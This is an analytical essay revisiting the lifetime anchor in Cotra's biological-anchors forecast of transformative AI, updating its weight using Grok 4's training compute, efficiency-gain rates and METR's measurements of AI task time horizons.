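At a rate of three times a year, Grok 4's run reached roughly the compute that the model expected for 2030, so the earlier sums apply to it. Cotra's distribution gave about an 8% chance that a run of that size would be enough, and the lifetime anchor contributed 2.5 percentage points of that. If such runs don't lead to TAI, a forecaster should remove that 8% and rescale the rest of the distribution, as in the affordability update.

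That leaves the lifetime anchor with 2.5 points out of 92, or 2.7%. A forecaster who started at 10% would end at between 5% and 6%, and one who started at 25% would end at 15%. The anchor's weight falls by a little under half in each case, so forecasters who disagreed at the start would still disagree. The anchor is spread over so many orders of magnitude that it loses only about a tenth of its probability each time training runs grow tenfold.

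The rate of efficiency gains matters less for this conclusion than for comparing medians. If efficiency improves by a factor of 6 a year, the run covers about two thirds of the lifetime distribution, and the 5% weight falls to about 2%. At Cotra's own rate for the anchor, a factor of 1.2 a year, the run is worth 1e27 FLOP, so it covers about a quarter of the distribution and the weight falls only to about 4%.

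A forecaster should not apply even these cuts in full. Cotra's requirement assumes a few years of work on training tasks as well as enough chips. The economy would also need time to adopt a transformative model after its training, so growth of 30% a year would not show up in the statistics within months. The affordability argument had the same weakness, but companies have since trained general-purpose models at sizes that the 2020 argument could cover only by reasoning about incentives.

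One way the anchor could be right has been nearly ruled out. Cotra thought researchers might design a large model that learns as efficiently as a baby, and her definition gave them until about 2025. No such model has appeared. Astral Codex Ten observes more broadly that the paradigm shift Yudkowsky expected had not occurred by 2026 and that scaling had mostly continued as predicted. This counts against the brain-inspired route as an account of the 2020 requirement, although few researchers tried it with anything like the money spent on language models. The anchor could still be right if a model much smaller than a brain is enough.

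Suppose instead that TAI arrives soon, from a run worth about 3e30 FLOP in 2020 terms. That would do little to vindicate the people who wanted a higher lifetime weight, because on the bell-curve approximation the lifetime and short-horizon anchors both have about a tenth of their probability within any one order of magnitude there. The short-horizon anchor started with four times the weight, so if we consider only those two, the lifetime anchor would end at about 20%. It would end lower if we included the medium-horizon and genome anchors. TAI at 1e29 FLOP would favor the lifetime anchor slightly more.

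Early TAI would be strong evidence that Cotra gave too little probability to the anchors that require the least computation. She gave the three lowest a combined 35%, and the people who wanted more would have been mostly right. It would be little evidence on whether the comparison with a human childhood was correct. Judging that would require looking at how developers trained the model, especially how much data it needed. Models that train on thousands of times more words than a child hears don't fit the idea behind the anchor well, even when their total computation does.

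The usefulness of current models isn't much evidence for the lifetime anchor either. In July 2020 Cotra already thought that networks trained on short examples, with techniques close to those of the time, could probably automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of paid work. She described how a company could automate customer service calls by training a language model on web text, fine-tuning it on call transcripts and then rewarding the answers that people rated highly. She expected similar gains in writing code. She thought all this was compatible with TAI needing far more computation. The useful models do weaken her continuity argument, which relied partly on AI adding little economic value in 2020.

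If TAI hasn't arrived by 2030, the case against the anchor will be much stronger. Growth in effective compute of 10.7 times a year would take the largest runs from 1e29 FLOP in 2025 to about 2e34 in 2030. Only about a tenth of the lifetime distribution lies above that, so the 5% would shrink to 1% or less. The short-horizon anchor would also have lost most of its probability, and the largest runs would be close to the medium-horizon anchor's median. In hindsight the 5% would look too high, but so would most of the weight Cotra gave the other low-compute anchors. If efficiency gains are smaller than estimated, these conclusions will take correspondingly longer to reach.

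### Task lengths and training horizons

Many forecasters now track how long a task AI models can complete, which looks like a direct test of Cotra's horizons. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put GPT-4 at 3.5 minutes and GPT-5 at 214 minutes, though a correction in March cut the values for recent models by up to 20%. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) put an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, but METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure anything longer. Epoch AI dates a 40% acceleration in this trend to October 2024, around when reasoning models appeared and developers turned to reinforcement learning.

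Sixteen hours is about 58,000 seconds, which is within the range of 1,000 to 1 million seconds that Epoch AI's guide gives for the medium-horizon anchor. Alexander argues that if serious self-improvement requires tasks lasting weeks to months, all three horizons were off by at least a factor of ten.

But METR measures the tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizons describe the examples it was trained on. A model trained on short examples may still be able to do long tasks, just as a student who learns arithmetic from one-minute problems can later spend a day on a tax return.

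By Cotra's formula, training a brain-sized model takes 6.5e30 FLOP with one-second examples and about 4e35 with 16-hour examples. Even if algorithms became six times more efficient each year, Grok 4's training run was equivalent to only 4e30 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of what the 16-hour examples would require. Unless the latest models' training runs were vastly larger than Grok 4's, either those models are much smaller than a brain or they learned to handle long tasks mostly from short examples.

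Both possibilities make TAI with relatively little training compute more likely than Cotra thought in 2020. She found a small model that learns from short examples the more plausible route to the lifetime anchor, but a larger model that does the same would fit the short-horizon anchor better. We can't distinguish the two from task lengths, which don't reveal the size of the model or the data it trained on.

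Training examples in reinforcement learning can be longer than a single word, because a model may work through a whole problem before it gets any reward. A small share of very long examples can account for most of the computation. METR's results would bear much more directly on Cotra's horizons if companies published the lengths of their training examples and how much computation the longest ones used.
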